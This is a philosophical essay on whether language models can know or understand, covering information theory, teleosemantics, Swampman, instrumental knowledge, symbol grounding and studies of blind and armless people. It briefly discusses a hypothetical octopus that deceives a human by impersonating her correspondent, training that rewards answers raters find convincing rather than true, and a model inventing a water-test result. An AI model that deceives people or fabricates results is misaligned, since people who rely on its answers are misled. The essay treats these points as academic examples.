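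Suppose a woman borrows a car and knows that its owner lets the tank run empty on one trip in 50. If the gauge is always accurate, a reading of "empty" raises the probability of an empty tank from 0.02 to 1, so the reading carries the information that the tank is empty.

Suppose instead that the gauge is right 99 times in 100, whether or not the tank is empty. If the tank is empty on 100 of 5,000 trips, the gauge shows "empty" on 99 of those and wrongly shows it on 49 of the other 4,900. An "empty" reading is therefore right 99 times out of 148, or about two times in three. A reading that shows fuel is right 4,851 times out of 4,852. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so a driver with this gauge never knows from the reading whether she has fuel, even on the thousands of trips when she is right.

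A threshold below 1 causes trouble, even though requiring 1 seems harsh. Suppose that a probability of 99% were enough for knowledge, and that a firm has 69 vans, each with an independent 99% chance of having fuel. The manager would know of each van that it has fuel, but the chance that they all do is slightly under a half, so if she concluded that they all did, she would more likely be wrong than right. Small chances of error also add up along a chain of messages, such as when a sensor sets off a siren, a neighbour hears the siren, and a cousin hears from the neighbour. Requiring a probability of 1 at every link prevents this.

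The difficulty is that hardly anything seems to have a probability of 1. The wire to the gauge might have corroded overnight, for example. Dretske answered that a sound wire is part of the channel that carries the signal, and that an imaginable fault doesn't lower the probability unless it is a real possibility. He allowed that people's interests and purposes help to settle which possibilities are real, and a defender of need might argue from this that knowledge depends on need. A pilot checks the tank with a dipstick where a driver trusts the gauge, because more depends on the answer. But the lives at stake can belong to somebody else. A machine that checked an airliner's tanks could meet the pilot's standard without being alive itself.

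### What makes a false alarm false?

Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. If the probability that the tank is empty is 1, the tank is empty. A gauge that shows "empty" when the tank is full gives no information about the tank, rather than false information. But beliefs are often false, so a belief can't just be a state that carries information.

If a state means whatever reliably sets it off, it is never wrong. Suppose the chemical sensor in the poisoned well responds to detergent as well as to the toxin. On this view, its siren means "toxin or detergent", and one or the other is in the well every time it sounds. This is awkward, because we would like to say that detergent sets off a false alarm.

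In 1981 Dretske tried to explain how a concept can be applied wrongly by distinguishing a learning period from later use. A child learns the concept of a cow while a teacher makes sure that only cows set it off. Later, a horse on a dark night can set it off by mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that nothing marks the moment when learning ends. He added that a horse on a dark night would also have set off the concept during the lessons, had the child seen one, so the concept indicated "cow or horse on a dark night" from the start.

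In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske turned to functions. A broken gauge still has the job of showing how much fuel there is, and because it has that job we can say that it gets the level wrong. The gauge got its job from engineers. For an animal, Dretske thought that learning could do the same work with nobody in charge. One of his examples is a jay that eats a monarch butterfly:

1. Some state in the jay's brain goes with the sight of a monarch.
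2. The jay eats the butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits.
3. Because that state indicated a monarch, learning connects it to a new piece of behaviour, which is leaving the insect alone.
4. The state now has the function of indicating monarchs, since that is why it controls what the jay does.

Later the jay refuses a viceroy, a similar-looking butterfly that Dretske took to be good food. The state is performing its function poorly, and the jay has made a mistake.

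Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, had already given natural selection the same role in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). While Dretske asked what a state indicated in the past, Millikan asked what had to be true for the state's user to do its own job. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, in which case a slap doesn't carry the information that there is danger. It still means danger, because diving helped the beavers' ancestors only when there was danger, and those occasions explain why beavers still slap and dive. For the same reason, an animal's alarm can mean "predator" even if the animal runs from every rustle in the grass and is wrong 99 times in 100.

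Millikan's theory also implies that the bacterium swimming towards a sugar it cannot use has made a mistake about food, because its receptors spread by leading its ancestors to food. Functions allow for error, but their defenders disagree about which error an animal has made. Philosophers have argued for decades about a frog that snaps at a small lead pellet. Millikan says that the frog has got something wrong about food, while Karen Neander held that it correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing, which in its ancestors' ponds was usually a fly.

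### Can training give a network functions?

On both theories, something has a function if it was kept because of what it did, whether or not it benefits the individual that has it. A honeybee's sting has the function of driving animals away from the hive, even though a worker that stings a mammal usually dies.

Training a neural network also keeps things because of what they do. Millière and Buckner describe a test of a language model's grammar that gives it "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The noun "cabinet" is a distraction. During training, an algorithm strengthens the connections that make the correct next word more probable. Over a great many sentences, a state that varies with whether the subject is singular or plural comes to control the verb because it varies in this way. This is close to the third step in the jay story. If "cabinet"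 causes the network to write "is", its internal state has misrepresented the keys.

Those who think knowledge requires biological need can point out that the butterfly made the jay sick, which has never happened to a network. Dretske himself thought that this kind of learning depends on reward and punishment, and that what rewards an animal depends on what it wants and needs. But the sickness's role in the explanation is to change which state controls which behaviour, and an error signal in a computer does that too. Defenders of need would have to show that such a change gives a state a function only if it hurts the learner.

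She may also say, as Jonas said of the torpedo, that a machine's functions belong to the people who built it. That is plausible for a fuel gauge, but less so for the state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, because nobody at the company planned that state and researchers had to look for it afterwards.

Some philosophers of biology offer her a better reply. They hold that a part has a function only if it helps to maintain the system that maintains it, as a heart does. By that standard, nothing in a language model has a function, because its internal states don't keep the computer running. She can adopt this theory of function, but she needs a reason to prefer it. The need to explain error isn't such a reason, because Dretske and Millikan explain error without the theory.

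The bigger difficulty is to say which function training confers. A language model first learns to predict text. If villagers have written many times that their well is safe, a state that helps to predict their sentences has the function of indicating what people write about the well, regardless of whether the water is safe. Later training can change this because, as Millière and Buckner stress, it optimises a model for functions beyond predicting the next word. If developers reward answers that laboratory results confirm, they select for states that track the condition of wells, but if they reward answers that raters find convincing, they may select for states that track what convinces raters. Natural selection has a similar problem, because it would have favoured villagers who feared a demon in the well as much as those who feared arsenic.

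### Swampman and the lightning-made car

If a thing's functions come from its history, a thing without a history has no functions. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, the Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it does not recognise anyone, because it has never met these people, and that it means nothing by its words.

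Millikan and Dretske accepted this kind of conclusion. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske supported it by imagining that lightning in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota. The copy has a dial where the original had its fuel gauge, but the pointer doesn't move as the tank empties. In a factory-built car, the gauge would be broken, but the copy's pointer isn't broken because there is nothing it is supposed to do.

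Many philosophers find it absurd to say that Swampman has no beliefs, because it drives safely through traffic and leaves the building if it smells smoke. Functionalists can count it as a believer because its states have the right causes and effects from the first second. Even they may doubt that it *knows* much at first. It is sure that there is milk in Davidson's fridge, but neither the milk nor the fridge helped cause that belief, so if there is milk, Swampman is right by luck. Once it opens the fridge and sees the milk, its belief no longer depends on luck.

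Swampman is useful for testing the claim that knowing requires biological need, because it has needs but no history. It must breathe and drink from the moment it exists. A trained network has a long history of selection but nothing it must obtain to stay alive. Millikan would therefore credit the network with representations before she credited Swampman with any, while a follower of Jonas or Thompson would do the reverse. So someone who defends biological need can't simply borrow Millikan's theory, even though most of its examples are animals.

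### Do language models have instrumental knowledge?

A recent dispute in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* applies these ideas to language models. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has in virtue of a set of abilities. A language model can give roughly true and relevant answers to a wide range of questions by working out what kind of task the text in front of it poses. They contrast this with the "worldly knowledge" that people typically have, which a person grasps by using a world model, a simplified inner copy of how things are arranged and what causes what.

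As an example, Yildirim and Paul asked OpenAI's GPT-4 ten times in 2023 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. A person who pictures the objects would hardly notice the change. Yildirim and Paul suggested that the model might be comparing how plausible the two phrases sound, which works less well for rarer words. GPT-4 is an old model, and we can infer little about current models from its errors, but they illustrate how one kind of knowledge might exist without the other.

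Yildirim and Paul also asked whether a system trained on text could acquire worldly knowledge. A network is too small to store all its training text, so it has to compress it, and one good way to compress descriptions of a world is to model how that world works. They admitted that it takes a leap of faith to believe that language models do this. Their best evidence came from a small network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Its only training data was the move lists of more than a million games of random legal play, from which it learned to predict legal next moves. The researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match the new board.

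Yildirim and Paul were cautious about this result. Othello is tiny, and a million games cover it far more densely than the internet covers life. Its squares and discs also come in a fixed list, each with its own symbol, and few things outside board games can be listed this way. Because a world model takes a lot of computation to run, they expected one to develop only as far as the training tasks required. They thought that in most realistic settings, a language model's instrumental knowledge would include only a little worldly knowledge.

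In their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson rejected even this. They wrote that "the map does not know the way home" and that an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use these tools, but the tools have none. A map has no destination to reach, and an abacus has no debts to pay. They argued that language models are tools in the same way.

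They also disliked the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists already use for knowledge of what one's own actions do, such as a rat's discovery that pressing a lever brings food. Guessing the next word is different. The letter also argues, using the example of a traffic light, that no amount of prediction could produce an understanding of causes.

Goddu and colleagues counted three leaps of faith rather than one. The first is to think that a model of something could become the thing it models. The second is to think that detecting patterns could be a way to acquire causal knowledge. The third is to treat language models as agents. Goddu and colleagues say that these systems perform only our tasks, never their own, and don't really do anything. On their view, even a model's answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

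The comparison with a map makes some of these arguments sound more convincing than they are. A map doesn't change when a bridge collapses, and somebody has to read it, whereas a language model that is told about the collapse can suggest another road. The activity inside the Othello network matched the board, and changing that activity also changed what the network did next. Something can also be used as a tool and still have knowledge. A guide dog knows where the kerb is even when it is leading a blind man to a shop it has no wish to visit. Relevance may well depend on our judgement, but whether the water contains arsenic does not.

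Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that the dog has ends of its own, even if the shop isn't one of them. That is a real difference between a dog and a language model. But the claim about tools then supports their conclusion only with the further premise that only a being with its own ends can know anything. The letter supports this premise by citing the paper by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman that uses the engine block example. It gives someone who doubts that paper no new reason to accept the premise.

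Yildirim and Paul replied in the same journal, in a short response whose title includes the phrase "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". That fits their earlier suggestion that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge rather than a lesser amount of the familiar kind. Their definition had shifted a little by then. In the journal version of their article, Yildirim and Paul (2024) describe instrumental knowledge as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". This defines it by how the system got it, whereas the earlier wording defined it by what the system can do with it. A robot that read about wells and a robot that tested the water might have the same abilities, but they would be classed alike only under the earlier definition.

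### Truth, belief and reliability

Another approach keeps a single kind of knowledge but sets weaker conditions for it. One such theory is reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman did much to develop. In its simplest version, someone knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs about such things.

The condition about belief is the one that bears on drives. In *Inquiry* (1984), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained belief and desire together. To believe that the well is poisoned, on his account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the well were poisoned and one's other beliefs were true. Something without desires therefore could not have beliefs. Anyone who accepts Stalnaker's account but wants to say that language models have beliefs must either find some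 minimal equivalent of desire in them or adopt a less demanding notion of belief. Yildirim and Paul avoid this choice by defining instrumental knowledge in terms of a system's abilities, without requiring belief.

Reliability replaces the justification required by the traditional analysis. If a gauge that is right 99 times in 100 counts as reliable, this requirement is also weaker than Dretske's probability of 1. The weaker requirement brings back the problem of the 69 vans, though most people tolerate that problem in everyday life.

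Under these conditions, one can ask only whether a model knows a particular thing, not whether it knows things in general. A model may be very reliable about the symptoms of arsenic poisoning but unreliable about whether a particular well contains arsenic. If a villager tells it that her well is poisoned, it can use that sentence in everything it writes next, but it would do the same if she were lying. If it is connected to a sensor and a laboratory, it may come to meet the condition for that well too.

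Knowledge requires some condition on how answers are produced internally, as well as truth and reliability. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. If the table contained only true answers, the machine would be perfectly reliable, yet few people would say that it knows anything. A reliabilist can exclude Blockhead only if belief requires more than giving the right replies. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't Blockheads, because they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

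### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) hold that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from the observation that when somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They don't rely on a theory of any of these states to begin with, and they insist that they are not functionalists. They then reach their conclusion through links between mental states, such as the one between answering a question and having beliefs.

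They then take up eight things that critics say ChatGPT lacks. Several closely resemble requirements that Schopenhauer's successors defend, including a body, a capacity for pleasure and a wellbeing that things could improve or damage. The others include justification and grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for. In each case, one can deny either that ChatGPT lacks the thing or that a mind must have it.

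Cappelen and Dever hold that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs. They also consider the objection that language models lack a body. Setting aside crude versions, they suggest it might mean that a system without a body can't revise its beliefs when the world changes, or that it has no causal connection with the world. A language model does have some causal connection, through the people who wrote its training text and those who type to it, and a model that can search or read a sensor has more.

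One argument against ChatGPT having desires is that desires require a capacity for pleasure and displeasure, which it lacks. Cappelen and Dever note that pleasure plays no part in some views of desire. If wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, the agent that runs the village's water supply wants clean water in the pipes. This makes the drive requirement very easy to meet. A defender of the requirement will say that this sense of "want" leaves out what she cared about. The question is then whether wanting something without having a stake in it is enough for knowledge and understanding.

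Cappelen and Dever argue more convincingly against two fallacies. The first is the claim, often made by critics, that a language model is "just" autocomplete. They reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars, so a critic who says "just" has to show that the description leaves nothing out. (The letter about maps and abacuses does a little better, since it specifies what tools lack.) The second is to treat a model's blunders as evidence that it has no mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that children obviously have minds, even though they invent things, give irrelevant answers and burst into tears over something an imaginary friend told them.

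The comparison works for minds but less well for knowledge. A child who makes up an answer has a rich inner life but doesn't know the answer. If a model makes up the result of a water test, that shows it doesn't know what is in the water, but not whether it has beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever's starting point is also open to attack. A sceptic who thinks that knowing requires a stake will argue that ChatGPT has no stake and so doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT plainly does know this, so either it has a stake or knowing doesn't require one. Both arguments are valid. Which to accept depends on whether one is more sure that ChatGPT knows things or that knowing requires a stake, and the sceptic regards remarks like "it understood my question" as a loose way of talking.

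People also say that a chess computer wants to win and thinks its queen is in danger, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed, and this helps them predict its moves. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* offers a way to distinguish between such systems by treating a state as more of a belief the more widely the system can draw on it, which can be measured. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern one game and lead to no conclusions outside it, while a language model has a far larger stock of belief-like states.

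### How much depends on the word "know"?

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took standard definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would mean for a language model. They found inconsistencies and gaps in how language-processing researchers use the concept. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they prefer and whether language models can know anything. The fact that people can sensibly be asked which definition they prefer suggests that some of the disagreement is about what the word "knowledge" means.

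Experiments can settle part of the dispute over instrumental knowledge. They can show whether a state inside a network varies with the facts, whether the network uses that state, what its training selected for, and whether it would correct itself if the facts changed. The two sides could agree on every such result for the Othello network and still disagree about whether it knows where the discs are. A term such as "instrumental knowledge" would then give them a name for what they agree on. *Six misconceptions about large language models* makes a similar distinction for understanding, separating functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have.

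Explaining knowledge in terms of abilities does not seem to require that the knower have needs of its own. Piccinini and Hetherington hold that knowing a fact is a form of know-how, which consists in knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact itself, and use it to guide action when needed. They have brains in mind, and write about systems that control organisms. But the water agent also represents what the sensor detects and closes a valve because of it. "When needed" could refer to the village's need for clean water, and the agent would still be using the fact to guide what it does. If the agent falls short of knowledge on this account, the more likely reason is that its representation is not properly grounded in the fact.

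The philosopher Edward Craig argued in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. This purpose gives a reason to apply the word in some cases and not others. For example, a thirsty stranger wants to find somebody who can tell her whether the well is safe. By that test, whether a model knows the answer depends on its access to this morning's laboratory result, not on any need for water.

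People also use "know" to hold each other to account, as in the accusation "You knew the well was poisoned", which nobody would make against a fuel gauge. A defender of the concern requirement could say that she means this use, and that only someone to whom the outcome can matter can properly be accused. She may be right about blame, but someone can know a thing without being open to blame. A two-year-old who has watched her father hide the biscuits knows where they are, long before anyone would hold her responsible for what she knows.

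## Does understanding need senses or a body?

The two-year-old knows where the biscuits are because she watched her father hide them. A language model trained only on text has never seen anything, and many people think it lacks knowledge or understanding for that reason. They accept the body requirement, the claim that knowing or understanding requires senses or a body that acts in the world. Researchers can partly test this claim by studying people born without a sense or a limb, and machines with cameras.

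### Words defined by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads her to more characters she can't read. If she already spoke another language, she might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because she would know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought she could never do it if Chinese had to be her first language. The symbol grounding problem is how a symbol can mean something to the system that uses it, and not just to the people who read the output.

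Harnad's solution starts with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a creature needs internal copies of the shapes they cast on its retina. To recognise something as a horse, it also needs a filter for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, which he suggested a neural network could learn. The word "horse" is then connected to horses without relying on other words. If "stripes" is connected to stripes in the same way, someone who has never seen a zebra can learn that it is a horse with stripes and recognise one when she sees it.

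Even on Harnad's theory, only some words need a direct connection to the senses. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues worked out how few these could be. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. A learner gets stuck wherever the arrows form a loop, as when "big" means "large" and "large" means "big". But if she knows one word in every loop, she can work out all the others from their definitions. The smallest set with a word from every loop was about 1% of the dictionary.

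That requirement is much weaker than it first appears, since a person could in principle learn the other 99% of words from reading. But the calculation doesn't show where the remaining 1% must get their meaning.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied Harnad's problem to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means getting from e to i. Because a system trained only to predict text is given expressions without any i, they conclude that it cannot learn which i goes with which e, however much text it is trained on.

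In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. The octopus has no idea what she means, and Bender and Koller think its deception would fail here, if A survived to notice. They gave A's question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which produced the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

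This has not held up as a forecast about behaviour. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story so that A never discovers the octopus's deception, and ask whether its messages would mean anything even then.

One part of the original argument does not depend on the octopus making mistakes. If someone lowered a coconut and a mango into the sea, the octopus could not tell which was which, although it could say a good deal about both. This is a real gap in its knowledge, but the octopus may still have learned something about coconuts, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Similarly, a prisoner who never saw the sky but heard the times of high tide every day could work out that something comes round every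 24 hours and 50 minutes, but not that this thing, the moon, is white.

Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Developers now usually train a model further on people's ratings of its replies, which give it some information about what those people wanted. The model therefore learns from more than expressions (e), though it is open to dispute whether the ratings are enough to supply the missing communicative intents (i).

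### A mind with no senses at all

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the general claim behind the octopus thought experiment. In his formulation, the claim is that, necessarily, anything that thinks can sense at that time or could sense earlier. A person who keeps thinking after losing her senses is therefore not a counterexample. He also defines sensing broadly, so that it's enough to take in outside input, have sensory experience, or represent things the way a picture does. Because these choices make the claim as easy as possible to satisfy, a counterexample to it also refutes stricter versions.

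His counterexample is what he calls a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and cannot form mental images. The classic similar case is the floating man of the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna. In it, God creates a man fully grown in empty space, with his eyes covered, his limbs spread so that they don't touch, and no air that he can feel against his skin. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he exists, but would affirm nothing about his limbs or any other object.

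Chalmers admits that the floating man is an imperfect example. He is able to see, even if he has nothing to look at, and he may feel the position of his limbs. No real person will do either. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had touch, taste and smell. A baby born with no working senses whatever would very probably never learn to think. So Chalmers turns to an imaginary AI system with no inputs, which begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His argument then runs:

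1. If a pure thinker is possible, thinking does not require senses.
2. We can conceive of a pure thinker without any obvious contradiction.
3. What we can conceive of in this way is possible, unless we find a reason why it isn't.
4. Nobody has found such a reason.
5. So thinking does not require senses.

Chalmers devotes most of his argument to the fourth step. Thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses, as water turned out to be H₂O. He looks at five theories that could show this, including the theories that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations and that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. He says that in each case the evidence supports a weaker version, which applies only to some concepts or some thinking. The concept of red may well consist partly of something visual, but it is much harder to believe this of the concept of two.

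Arithmetic is a good candidate for understanding without senses. Schopenhauer held that concepts are empty unless they lead back to perception, but he also put arithmetic further from perception than any other reasoning. A system whose states are related to each other exactly as the numbers are may need nothing more to think about numbers. It is less clear what would make the states of a system sealed off from the outside world be about one thing in that world and not another. Chalmers answers that a pure thinker, which has no senses, could think about the world's structure. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that three unnamed quantities obey a certain law. It could not think about Barack Obama or water in the way we do, because it has no connection to either.

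A pure thinker that could also read and write would be connected to Obama through sentences containing his name that other people wrote because of him. Most of us are connected to Napoleon in the same way. Chalmers thinks that such a being could refer to people and substances and learn a lot about them from testimony. He says that language models' lack of eyes and ears doesn't show that they aren't such beings, but he doesn't claim that they are.

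Chalmers also concedes that a thinker without senses could not fully grasp redness, pain, loudness, what it is to dance or ride a bicycle, or perhaps space as we see it. Such a thinker would resemble Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. She can use the word "red" correctly but lacks something that a child who has seen a tomato has. In his slides for a debate two months later, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He suggests that the models of that time might behave as if they understood without having the experience, and that at some point the question of whether they *really* understand becomes one about what the word means.

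### Is a picture any better than a word?

If some words must connect to something outside language, it seems natural to connect them to pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this misses the problem. They find researchers using "grounding" for five different relations, which the word "well" can illustrate:

- Referential grounding connects the word to actual wells.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to an inner image of a well, or to an inner representation of hauling up a bucket.
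- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "water" and "deep".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they make sure that they mean the same well.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to stored information, such as a database of wells.

Only referential grounding is enough by itself to connect a representation to the world. An inner image of a well is also inside the system, so we can ask what makes it an image of that well, just as we asked about the word. Harnad would answer that the well causes the image, through light and the retina. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that, but then the causal connection grounds the image, and text has causal connections to the world too. Their own account also requires a history in which a state acquires the function of carrying certain information, much as in the theories of Dretske and Millikan. On this view,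 a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They think that some language models meet both conditions, especially those that developers have trained on people's judgments of their replies.

They stress that this would remove only one obstacle and is not an argument that language models understand or know anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters here, but holds that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

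The argument seems right that a picture's connection to the world doesn't come from its being pictorial. But a camera pointed at the well, like the sensor in the shaft, has a practical advantage over a book because what it registers changes when the well does. A system that depends on text can refer to the well and still have badly outdated information about it.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but that this doesn't require a body, by which they mean presence in physical space. They count anything as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They say language models show that prediction needs no grounding. The other three need an environment that behaves consistently and responds to what the agent does, but it can be digital.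 They describe an agent that has to earn a set amount of money online. It sells code fixes, builds small tools, compares what each brings in and does more of what pays. A human helper carries out its instructions when a website requires a person.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge. Someone who thinks a body is required could also claim to be partly right, because the internet agent takes in signals, acts on something outside itself and finds out what happened. If "senses" and "a body that acts" mean no more than that, the agent has both, and it also has a person to do physical tasks for it. The dispute is then about whether the body must be made of matter, which few people cared about. Ma and Narayanan's most interesting concession concerns physical intuition, such as a feel for how things fall or how to grip them. They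 think a system could learn it from images and sound, but that bodily experience may be the only practical way.

### What blind people know about appearances

John Locke thought that a person born blind could not understand colour. If he was right, people who have never seen should have at most memorised phrases about it. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested a wider range of visual knowledge in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). They compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. Everyone ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. In another task they heard the names of several animals and picked the one with a different shape.

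The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour. Blind people did worst on colour, although the researchers found that it was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. If blind people relied on remembering what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey, they should have done best on colour. The pattern of their answers suggested that they instead work out an animal's looks from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but can't infer that an elephant is grey from the kind of animal it is.

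*Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, describes a 2021 study in which Kim and other colleagues asked blind and sighted people two main questions about colour. The first was to name a common colour of things such as strawberries, trousers and fire engines. The second was how likely two things of the same kind, picked at random, were to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did on the first question, but the groups did not differ on the second. Both thought that two strawberries or two fire engines would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not. They also gave similar reasons, saying that plants and animals get their colours from nature, while people choose the colours of trousers to suit their taste. The two groups also made similar judgments about objects the researchers had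 invented, which nobody could have heard described.

Even the blind participants' mistakes showed some understanding of what colour does. Some said that polar bears are black, to absorb heat in a cold place, and the bears do have black skin under their fur. Nearly all the sighted participants said that the bears are white, for camouflage. Someone who merely repeated phrases they had heard would not have answered "black".

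Trott adds that blind people's judgments of which colours resemble each other often correlate well with sighted people's, though they vary more. He also mentions people with aphantasia, who clearly understand language though they can't form mental images at will. Their case counts against the view that understanding a sentence means picturing what it describes, and so does the number of words that nobody could picture. By one calculation he quotes, a run of five words has a 73% chance of including one at least as abstract as "idea".

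Blind people can explain and predict facts about colour, including in new cases, which is most of what "understanding" has meant so far. Like Mary, they don't know what red looks like, and nobody in these studies claimed they do.

### Recognising actions without arms

Some theories tie understanding to movement rather than sight. Certain areas of the brain become active both when a person reaches for a cup and when she watches someone else do it. On one view, she understands what the other person is doing because her brain rehearses the same movement. If so, people born without arms should have trouble understanding other people's arm movements, because they have none of their own to rehearse.

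In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation Without Motor Simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested whether people need to silently rehearse an action to understand it. They compared people born with no arms, or with very short ones, with people whose arms had developed typically. The two groups perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions equally efficiently. Both also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it was, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm to reach. Researchers had taken this error as a sign of silent rehearsal, but because people without typical arms made it too, it must have another source, presumably in vision.

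The study included only a handful of people without arms, because the condition is rare. Someone who thinks understanding needs a body could also point out that many such people eat, write and pick things up with their feet, so they know from experience what it is to reach for a cup and want what is in it. They just can't do it with an arm, so the study is evidence against needing a matching limb, but not against needing a limb of some kind.

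In a 2023 study, however, the two researchers found that people born without arms recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions in point-light animations, which reduce a moving person to a few dots at the joints. They had no such difficulty with ordinary displays. Having done a movement seems to help a person recognise it when there is little to see, but people can also recognise movements they have never made.

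### What language models miss

If text carries most of what people know about the world, language models should come close to people on most features of a word's meaning and fall short where the senses matter. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used two surveys in which some 4,300 people had rated English words. In one, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of the senses, and how much they use their hands, feet, mouth and other parts of the body in dealing with it. The researchers had language models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,400 of the same words.

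The models' ratings were most like people's on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less alike on sensory features, and least alike on movement features. Models trained partly on images came closer to people on features related to vision. Those models were also newer, but general improvement alone would not explain why the gain was greatest on visual features.

It is less clear what the mismatch shows about understanding. A person asked how much she uses her feet in dealing with a ladder can consult her own experience, whereas a model has to estimate what the average person would say. A blind person would presumably give unusual ratings for vision without misunderstanding the words. The models are also several generations old. The study does support the claim that text conveys how people feel about things better than it conveys how they handle them.

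Other results suggest that text conveys a lot even about the structure of sensory experience. Chalmers reports studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which a model trained on text arranged colour names in nearly the same pattern as a model that had also seen images. In one of these studies, Roma Patel and Pavlick gave language models some examples that paired colour names with the numbers computer screens use to display them. The largest model could then often name colours that were not in the examples. It seemed to have already learned how the colours relate to one another, and to need only a few examples to match those relations to the numbers. This roughly fits Harnad's work on dictionaries, since a few connections to the outside world can serve for a great many words.

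For the same reason, adding images makes little difference to some tasks. Chalmers notes that the 2023 versions of GPT-4 with and without image input did about equally well in law exams and other written tests. But training on images has not been enough for tasks that concern bodies and movement. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that mistook the dots of a slightly rotated point-light figure for a constellation. The paper reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to recognize a human being in such displays. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but a small rotation could still cause it to make mistakes. On moving displays, the models discussed in the paper still performed much worse than people.

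Kadambi and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems need a body, including an inner state to regulate. That explanation is doubtful, because one Gemini model did better than the one before it and neither had a body. The people born without arms also did worse with moving dots, and nobody concluded that they failed to understand what reaching is.

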